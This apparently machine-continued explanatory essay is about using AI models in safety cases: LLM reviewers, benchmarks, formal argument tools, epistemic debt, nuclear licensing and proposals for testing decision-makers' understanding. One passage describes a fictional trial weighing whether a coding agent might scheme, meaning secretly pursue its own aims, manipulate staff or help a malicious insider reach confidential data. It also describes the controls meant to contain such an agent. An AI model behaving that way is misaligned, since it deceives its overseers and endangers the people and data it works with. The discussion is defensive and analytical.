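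The duplicate labels also led to a substantive mistake. Two claims in the pump's safety case were labeled G3. The claim that the design addressed the danger of overdose had no supporting evidence, but the claim about underdose did. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that the overdose claim lacked evidence, while Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly reported that both claims lacked it. An engineer who trusted Gemini's review would have searched for evidence that was already in the diagram.

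The models gave the cases similar average marks, but their agreement on individual cases was close to chance, with multi-rater kappa values from −0.16 to 0.15. A company that could choose its AI reviewer could therefore pick one that rated its safety case highly.

These four models are old by December 2026 standards, and current ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But a better model wouldn't solve every problem in the study. The models often flagged documents as missing when the documents existed but the researchers had not been able to supply them. Human assessors have the same difficulty when a company shows them only its report. The researchers also had no agreed list of the faults in each case, so they could rate how helpful a review seemed but couldn't measure what share of the faults it found.

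#### Choosing between safety proposals

A more recent test used research proposals instead of safety cases, but it requires similar judgement because nobody can look up the right answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals for experiments. They then asked models to pick the better proposal in 92 pairs where the researchers had scored one clearly higher. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

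With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. A model that guessed would score at least 60% about 4% of the time. If ten models guessed independently, at least one would reach 60% about a third of the time.

Claude Fable 5 did better, choosing correctly in 69% of 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 are part of the 92, it chose correctly in only about 4 of the remaining 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question it was given. A reviewer with this bias would be a poor judge of safety cases, since a safety case can answer the regulator's question well and still be wrong.

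The human figure also depends on discussion and on which judgments are counted. The researchers first scored proposals alone, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, they agreed 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among researchers who felt strongly confident, and to 77% once Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with a large difference in score. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the models had no chance to talk to one another. One of the benchmark's creators conceded that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

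Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance on TASTE. This may be because many tasks in the general tests have results that a program can check, so developers can train models on those tasks. A safety case for a rare disaster seldom gets a result that a program can check, so it is more like the proposals in TASTE.

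### Why copying small examples proves little

The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap for AI safety suggests that AI could generate certification documents automatically. Graydon and Lehman, who work on safety-critical avionics at NASA, looked for scientific support for such enthusiasm about AI in certification. They found 14 works on language models and assurance arguments. Seven dealt with generating arguments, six with defeaters and four with translating arguments into formal language, and some covered more than one use. Only eight of the 14 described a study of whether the method worked.

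Some of these studies tested a model's knowledge of the notation, asking, for example, whether a claim can have several supporting claims. The answers are in manuals that anyone can find online, and someone who has memorised them may still be unable to write a good argument. Other studies compared several models or ways of instructing them. Such comparisons can show which is best, but not whether any is good enough.

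Six works tested whether a model could reproduce an argument or a set of defeaters that people had written. Graydon and Lehman give two reasons to distrust a good result. The examples came from papers published before the models finished training, so a model might remember them. They were also small and academic, and left out much of what real certification requires. Reproducing a 40-element diagram does not show that a model can find the right evidence among the records of a whole aircraft. Graydon and Lehman concluded in 2025 that there was no evidence that this ability extends to full safety arguments in any industry.

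They also showed that plausible text can be about the wrong subject. A web search for safety cases for "PES", the engineering abbreviation for programmable electronic systems, returned an AI summary about personal protective equipment such as masks and gloves. That error is easy to see, but an engineer would have more trouble noticing a paragraph about the wrong version of the right component.

Graydon and Lehman describe language models as producing text without regard for its truth, which fits current models less well than those of 2024, but their argument about supervision does not depend on that description. An engineer who writes an argument has to decide what would support each claim and look for it, while one who supervises a model has to notice what is wrong or missing in a finished paragraph. Nobody had measured how well people do this with assurance arguments. Graydon and Lehman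 worry that automation makes the necessary thinking harder to do well and more tempting to skip.

A safety case can improve even if reviewers check it less carefully. Suppose engineers write 200 claims, six of which are wrong, and reviewers catch three of the errors, leaving three. If a model writes the same claims with only two errors, and bored reviewers catch neither, two remain. But the engineers now know less about the system, and they will need that knowledge when it changes. If the model makes more errors than the engineers did, the reviewers won't notice that either.

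### The case for automation

People who favour automation can argue that a tool does not have to be perfect to improve on safety cases written by hand, which have a poor record. The Nimrod safety case, for example, described a fire-suppression system that did not exist.

Revising a safety case faster can make it more accurate as well as cheaper. If engineers update the software every month but take six months to revise the argument, the argument is always out of date. With a model drafting the changes overnight, they have a chance to keep it current. Consistency also helps assessors. If the arguments for all railway crossings have the same layout, an assessor can see at once that one argument omits frost.

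The argument for using AI is strongest for finding defeaters (reasons to doubt the safety case), because a mistake there usually wastes only time. When AI drafts the safety case, a single false sentence can stay in it for years. Checking 171 doubts at 20 minutes each would take an engineer 57 hours, which is worthwhile if one of them prevents an accident. Human reviewers miss so many faults that an extra reader is likely to find something. The benefit depends on engineers adding the AI's list to their own. If they rely on it instead of looking for themselves, they may find fewer problems than before.

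Graydon and Lehman argue that the comparison should include cheaper alternatives. If a model is useful because it has learned common patterns of argument and common doubts, a company could instead give its engineers a catalogue of those patterns and a checklist of those doubts. They also question how much money AI would save, since the expensive part is the thinking rather than the typing.

### Building arguments from theories

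Bloomfield and colleagues took a different approach in Clarissa, a project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Their Synthesis Assistant uses formal logic to assemble arguments in Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation from reusable *theories*, and adds the evidence and defeaters that go with them. Each theory explains why a certain kind of evidence supports a certain kind of claim.

A theory for railway barriers might be that timed closures support a claim about closing time if the tests cover the full range of temperatures, the timer is accurate and the barrier has not changed since. The tool would apply this theory to Mill Lane, attach the log and create a defeater for any condition that the log did not meet. An engineer who had never thought of frost would see that the winter tests were missing, because whoever wrote the theory had thought about temperature.

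Bloomfield gives four reasons for building such a tool: fewer errors, faster and cheaper production, less needless variation between cases, and a way to explore design options. The tool can generate every argument that satisfies a given constraint, so engineers can compare alternatives before they settle on a design. It can also flag evidence that no claim uses. Bloomfield expects reviewers to spend most of their effort judging whether the theories are valid and relevant, and calls everything else "knitting".

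Bloomfield also worked out how this could fail:

- **Unreliable language models.** A generated structure may be plausible but wrong, in ways that reviewers find hard to detect.
- **Too few theories.** If nobody has written theories for an industry, the tool saves no effort.
- **Theories that are hard to follow.** Checking a theory may take as much understanding as checking the whole safety case.
- **Poorer discussion.** People who receive a finished argument may challenge it less, and miss the surprises that come from building one together.
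- **Loss of contact with reality.** The argument may fit together perfectly but have little to do with how people operate the system.

The shortage of theories is a practical problem that money and time could solve. Theories that are difficult to get right are a more serious problem, because a railway might use the same one at 400 crossings. If the theory omitted frost, all 400 arguments would share the fault, and their consistency would make it look like standard practice. But if the railway discovered the omission, it could correct every argument at once, which it could not do if 400 engineers had each written their own.

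Bloomfield presents the benefits as hypotheses and reports no trial comparing reviewers with and without the tool. Stating them partly answers NASA's complaint that people who propose AI for safety cases rarely explain why it should help. A company can now test, for example, whether reviewers who read only the theories find as many faults as those who read the whole argument.

### Epistemic debt

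Programmers who use AI can produce working software that they don't understand well enough to repair. Bloomfield calls this *epistemic debt*, a term borrowed from an experiment with novice programmers. In *Mitigating 'Epistemic Debt' in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming*, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2026) divided 78 people into three groups. One wrote code by hand, another used an AI assistant freely, and the third had to explain the AI's code before adding it to their program.

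Both groups with AI got more done than the group without it. The researchers then took the AI away and asked people to do a maintenance task. Of those who had used AI freely, 77% failed, compared with 39% of those who had been required to explain the code. The two groups had produced similar amounts of working software, so this difference could not have been predicted from their output.

Safety engineers aren't novices, and someone who has maintained crossings for 20 years won't forget how a barrier works because a model drafted the report. The experiment also used a short programming exercise, whereas a safety case takes months to build. It therefore can't show how many safety engineers would fail a similar test.

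A programmer who misunderstands some code often finds out when the program crashes, but an engineer who misunderstands a safety argument may get no warning for decades, because the accident that would expose the mistake is so rare. The result is also most relevant to people still learning. If junior engineers learn how a plant can fail by writing its safety case, and a model now writes the first draft, the industry may have fewer experts in 20 years to supervise the models. Britain's nuclear industry is already short of people who understand both plants and safety arguments.

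### AI in nuclear licensing

Nuclear companies have begun to use AI for some of this work. In July 2025 Microsoft and the US government's Idaho National Laboratory announced a tool that drafts the engineering and safety reports developers need for construction permits and operating licences. At the Diablo Canyon plant in California, staff use software from the company Atomic Canyon to search the plant's records. The pressure to go faster comes partly from government. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

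Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf criticise this trend in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute. They object to treating licensing as paperwork because, in their view, engineers and regulators establish that a plant is safe through analysis and challenge, and a tool that produces the documents faster can bypass that process. They also warn that generated text can contain small errors that reviewers overlook because they trust the tool too much. The report's subtitle, *The Undermining of Nuclear Regulation in Service of AI*, reflects a wider concern that AI's demand for electricity is becoming a reason to weaken the rules.

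The developers answer that their tool only puts information from existing engineering material into the right section of a document, while people carry out the analysis and verify the result. This addresses the fear that a language model will decide whether a reactor is safe, but it doesn't show that people will verify the text carefully. Graydon and Lehman found that nobody had measured how well people can do this. An 18-month deadline also gives them less time to check.

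The objections apply much more to drafting safety cases with AI than to searching records with it. An engineer who can find a 40-year-old maintenance record in seconds may understand the plant better as a result. If the Nimrod team had searched the RAF's records this way, it might have seen how often fuel leaked and corrected its estimate. If it had instead asked a model to draft a new safety case from the old one, the model would probably have repeated the mistake about fire suppression.

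## Can engineers and regulators be asked to show that they understand?

A good safety case used to be reasonable evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system, because they would have struggled to write it otherwise. It is weaker evidence when deadlines are short and an AI model can draft the argument. Bloomfield therefore wants people to demonstrate their understanding separately, and proposes two documents for this. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) sets out what each document should contain and includes draft examples for a fictional company.

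### The two documents

The *Understanding Basis* is an argument that the available understanding is good enough for one particular decision. A specialist writes it, starting from a safety case that follows Assurance 2.0, the method in which authors justify every step and record every doubt. The specialist then assesses:

- whether the parts of the argument fit together, and whether they do so only because someone left out an awkward fact
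- how the evidence ties the argument to the real system
- which simplifications the argument relies on, and why each is accurate enough for this decision
- how the argument compares with what people in other fields believe, and what explains any surprising difference

In a *Personal Understanding Statement*, the person who has to decide claims to understand enough to do so and supports that claim on four subjects: the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision and the consequences of getting it wrong, and the reasons for considering this option instead of another. Barrett and colleagues treat the last subject as a condition that must be met, because someone could understand a product perfectly and still be answering the wrong question.

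On each subject, decision-makers separate what they can personally explain and defend from what they take on trust, and give reasons for the trust. They also list what they do not understand and record whether the decision depends on it. An inspector can approve a lift without knowing how the steel in its cable was made, if a reliable load test has shown that the cable is strong enough. If the decision does depend on something the inspector does not understand, the inspector has to learn more, find a trustworthy person who understands it, or decline to decide. Decision-makers also record any unease they cannot explain and check whether a specific doubt is behind it.

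### Two statements about a hospital

Suppose that an inspector has to decide whether an emergency department may use an AI triage tool, which ranks patients by how urgently they need a doctor. This statement would be an empty formality:

> I have reviewed the safety case for the triage tool, including its evidence, assumptions and limitations. I understand the system and its risks. I am satisfied that the remaining risks are acceptable and that the tool may enter service.

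The inspector could instead write:

> The tool may rank adult patients at Northfield Hospital for three months. In a test on 8,000 past visits, it ranked 12 of the 400 urgent patients as able to wait. Nine of those 12 had spoken through an interpreter, although only 40 of the 400 had needed one. I do not know why the tool does badly with these patients, and my decision depends on knowing why, so a nurse will rank them without it. The hospital sees about 90 other urgent patients a month, and I expect the tool to rank about two of them too low over the whole three months. I accept this because a nurse checks every waiting patient every 30 minutes, but I would not if the checks were two hours apart. I cannot judge the statistics myself, so I rely on Dr Anand, who repeated the test on the hospital's own records and does not work for the developer. I do not know how the model works internally,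 but my decision does not depend on that. I will suspend the tool if it ranks six urgent patients too low, if nurses miss more than one check in ten, or if the developer changes the model.

The first statement would work equally well for a railway barrier if the inspector changed the product's name. Nobody at the hospital could use it to find a mistake in the inspector's reasoning.

Several people could find something to dispute in the second. A nurse might know that on Saturday nights the checks are often two hours apart. A statistician might object that the estimate of two patients rests on only three misses among 360 people. If the true rate were twice as high, a test of that size would still find three or fewer misses about 15% of the time. A psychologist might cite *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024), in which psychologists trusted AI triage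 recommendations more when these matched their own judgement. If nurses are similar, they may be least likely to question the tool when a seriously ill patient looks well.

The second statement is still incomplete. The inspector has not explained why the hospital should use the tool instead of hiring another nurse, so the statement would fail at the gate that Barrett and colleagues describe. The inspector has also not named anyone with the right to challenge the decision. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which deals with AI in public services, recommends recording who can scrutinise an assessment, who justifies it and what triggers action.

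### Testing the person who signs

A consultant or a language model could have written the second statement for the inspector to sign. Bloomfield therefore suggests testing whether people can use what they claim to understand. The tests below apply this idea to the hospital, with pass marks adapted from those that Barrett and colleagues drafted.

| Test | At the hospital | To pass |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the argument as a narrative | Tell a receptionist how the tool could harm a patient and what should prevent it | The receptionist can correctly repeat the dangers and the safeguards |
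| Find a planted flaw | Read a version claiming that the tool "misses only 0.15% of patients" | The inspector sees that the 12 misses were among 400 urgent patients, which is 3% |
| Work with the AI assistant switched off | Defend the case, then spend 90 minutes looking for new doubts | A specialist judges at least two of the doubts new and credible |
| Predict the effect of a change | Write down what would happen if the hospital halved its night staff | The prediction is correct or well reasoned |
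| Say what would change the decision | List the results that would lead to suspension | Each is specific, measurable and relevant to an important claim |

The planted flaw is hard to spot because the arithmetic is right (12 is 0.15% of 8,000). To find it, an inspector has to know that most of the 8,000 patients could safely wait, so they were not cases the tool could miss.

These tests have weaknesses. People who know that a document contains planted flaws will probably read it more carefully than usual, so the test overstates how many they would normally find. Barrett and colleagues would hide the number of flaws in one version of the test, but that only partly solves the problem. In one of their explanation tests, the candidate passes if a listener can restate the argument without further help. A listener can accurately restate a mistaken argument, so a specialist also has to check the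 explanation.

### What the first trial showed

Bloomfield described the proposal as preliminary, and nobody in the later trial took the tests. Over 12 weeks, a team of four, supported by Bloomfield and a research leader, played specialists and decision-makers at RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wanted a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. The team considered the dangers that the agent would make mistakes and that it would *scheme*, meaning secretly pursue its own aims.

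The team started from a safety case about scheming that Google DeepMind had published. It did not transfer well, because Google had argued that the model was safe under Google's own oversight, which customers do not get with the model. Google's case also concerned a much greater harm, which the reviewers interpreted as more than $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. The team therefore added checks on the code and physical safeguards on the robots. It also replaced the question of whether to deploy the agent with a less risky decision, whether to pay for developing these controls and gathering evidence about them.

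Some of the most useful doubts came from looking at another field. The team read British guidance on *insider risk*, the danger that employees misuse their access, and realised that the safety case did not address whether the agent might manipulate staff or help a malicious employee reach confidential data.

Writing the personal statements also made team members admit gaps in their understanding of an argument they had helped to build. The member who dealt with the decision wrote that they did not understand where the safety case's target of 1 in 10,000 came from, and that the decision depended on that target. Nobody had derived it. The team's ordinary list of defeaters also included this problem, so an existing method could find it. The personal statement also named a person who could not properly approve the decision until someone had explained the target.

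Barrett and colleagues conclude that the method improved the design. They had no second team working on the same problem with an ordinary safety case, so the improvements may have come from four people spending 12 weeks thinking about the problem. RobotCorp had no real customers or deadlines, and most of the evidence for its new controls did not exist. Each team member covered only one of the four subjects, so nobody wrote a complete statement.

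Barrett and colleagues write that they devised tests of five abilities (reasoning, explaining, predicting, challenging and revising) for all four subjects, but the entry for revising the safety argument is "Test not yet developed". Under the drafts, decision-makers would also mark some of their own answers, which is a poor way to detect people who wrongly believe they understand something.

### Do pauses and prompts improve scrutiny?

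Bloomfield calls these tests a form of *designed friction*, meaning deliberate pauses, prompts and demands for explanation that make it harder to accept a convincing document without questioning it. Psychologists study similar devices as *cognitive forcing functions*. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), these began in safety-critical fields such as medicine and aviation. One example is requiring doctors to consider an alternative before they accept a diagnosis.

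Experts sometimes accept bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Among the very experienced radiologists, the share of correct readings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong. Training in AI does not remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received correct ones.

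*To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment in which some kinds of friction helped. People relied less on AI when the software made them think analytically than when it simply explained its recommendations. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy demanding thought, and people tended to like the systems they performed better with less.

Sankaranarayanan's experiment on epistemic debt used a stricter form of friction, requiring one group of programmers to explain AI-written code before they could add it. A second AI model scored each explanation from 1 to 5 and blocked the code until the score reached 3. A programmer who wrote only that a new button added a course to a list would score 1. To score 3, they had to explain how the parts of the code worked together and why. On a later repair task without AI, these programmers failed about half as often as those who had used AI freely.

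Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a gentler prompt in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors six fictional cases with advice from ChatGPT, and put serious errors into the advice for three of them. Some doctors also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw neither (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the traffic light showed them where to look, so they may have learned which advice to distrust without understanding the cases any better.

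Other prompts have failed. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) describes a trial in which some doctors and medical students completed a checklist called SLOW after each of ten cases. They had to consider whether they were sure, what was missing, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case was. Participants with the checklist got an average of 2.8 cases right, compared with 3.1 for those without it. They did not take significantly longer, so the researchers wondered whether they had simply clicked through. Doctors in separate interviews nevertheless liked the checklist and felt it improved their thinking. Only 76 of about 300 recruits gave usable answers, fewer than half the number the researchers had planned for, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

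*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three kinds of forcing function failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Training people to watch for their own biases has had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports that such training reduced errors among mental health professionals diagnosing bipolar disorder in children, but not among medical students working through cases on a computer.

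One possible explanation is that friction works better when someone checks the response. Doctors could tick every box in SLOW and carry on, while the programmers could not continue until they gave an adequate explanation. The studies differ in too many other ways to establish this. None of them involved safety cases, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that controlled studies of people overseeing AI mostly use artificial checking tasks. A doctor in these experiments had a short case with a known answer, whereas an assessor may spend months on an argument whose main claim nobody can test directly.

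### Costs and objections

The SLOW trial supports the objection that a personal statement will become another form to fill in. Companies would soon learn which phrases regulators accept, and might reuse template answers across projects. Barrett and colleagues intend people to develop the statement throughout a project, and they allow for a verdict that understanding is insufficient. Tests with new planted flaws would also be harder to prepare for than a fixed set of questions. A regulator could check how often the process delays or changes a decision. If all 200 of a company's statements are favourable, the regulator should suspect that people are only filling in the form.

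A longer file could reduce scrutiny. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking an answer took less effort than solving the problem. By the same logic, an Understanding Basis will help a regulator only if it is easier to check than the safety case it accompanies.

Decision-makers must also rely on what other people understand. The proposal allows this if they say whom they trust and why. But the chief executive may trust the technology director, who trusts the head of research, who trusts the safety engineers. If each of the three is right to trust the next person 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three are right only about 73% of the time. Barrett and colleagues leave open how an executive could justify relying on such a chain. The executive could shorten it by questioning the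 safety engineers directly.

The tests also take time from people who are already scarce. Someone who knows the system has to plant the flaws, prepare the changes and judge the answers, and could have spent those hours reviewing the safety case. Bloomfield has asked whether inspectors have enough time to do a credible job even now. Testing only what the decision depends on would save time, but people may find it difficult to be that selective. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports workshops in which participants had to oversee an AI system that graded exams. Most began by regrading all the exams themselves, and only later considered concentrating on the cases where a mistake mattered most.

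Legal risk is harder to deal with. If a patient dies after the inspector has written "I do not know why the tool does badly with these patients", a lawyer will quote that sentence in court. Barrett and colleagues want test results kept for audit, which could make people admit less. An inspector could reply that the statement also records what the hospital did about the problem, and that such a record is easier to defend than a general claim to have understood everything. A court might disagree, depending on the law and the facts. Organisations could encourage candour by keeping practice results private and recording only the final statement, but auditors would then see less of how the person reached it.

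### Measures that need no new document

An organisation can improve understanding without asking anyone to describe what they understand. Engineers who write their own safety case learn more about the system than those who hire a consultant to write it, though the regulator may still understand little of it. The engineers learn less if they let an AI model do the difficult parts.

Operators who join a review can correct statements that look reasonable on paper. At the hospital, an experienced triage nurse could quickly tell the inspector that the 30-minute checks do not happen on Saturday nights. That correction would probably help patients more than a carefully worded statement that relied on the checks. But the nurse may not know how the tool performs for rare illnesses, so the inspector still needs the test results.

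A guard, like the red signal at Mill Lane, would reduce how much the inspector has to understand. The hospital could add a fixed rule that no patient with a dangerously low oxygen level can go to the back of the queue, whatever the model recommends. The inspector could check that rule without understanding the model, but it would not protect seriously ill patients whose oxygen level was not dangerously low.

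Changing what the tool displays may also help. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline and chose whether to send medical help or contact the police. *Just Following AI Orders* reports that both clinicians and non-experts followed recommendations from a biased algorithm, choosing the police more often when the caller was described as African-American or Muslim. When the algorithm gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, their decisions stayed unbiased. A triage tool could similarly flag "rapid breathing" instead of advising that a patient can wait. The nurse would then judge whether the patient can wait, so the inspector would need to understand more about how nurses respond to flags and less about how the tool ranks patients.
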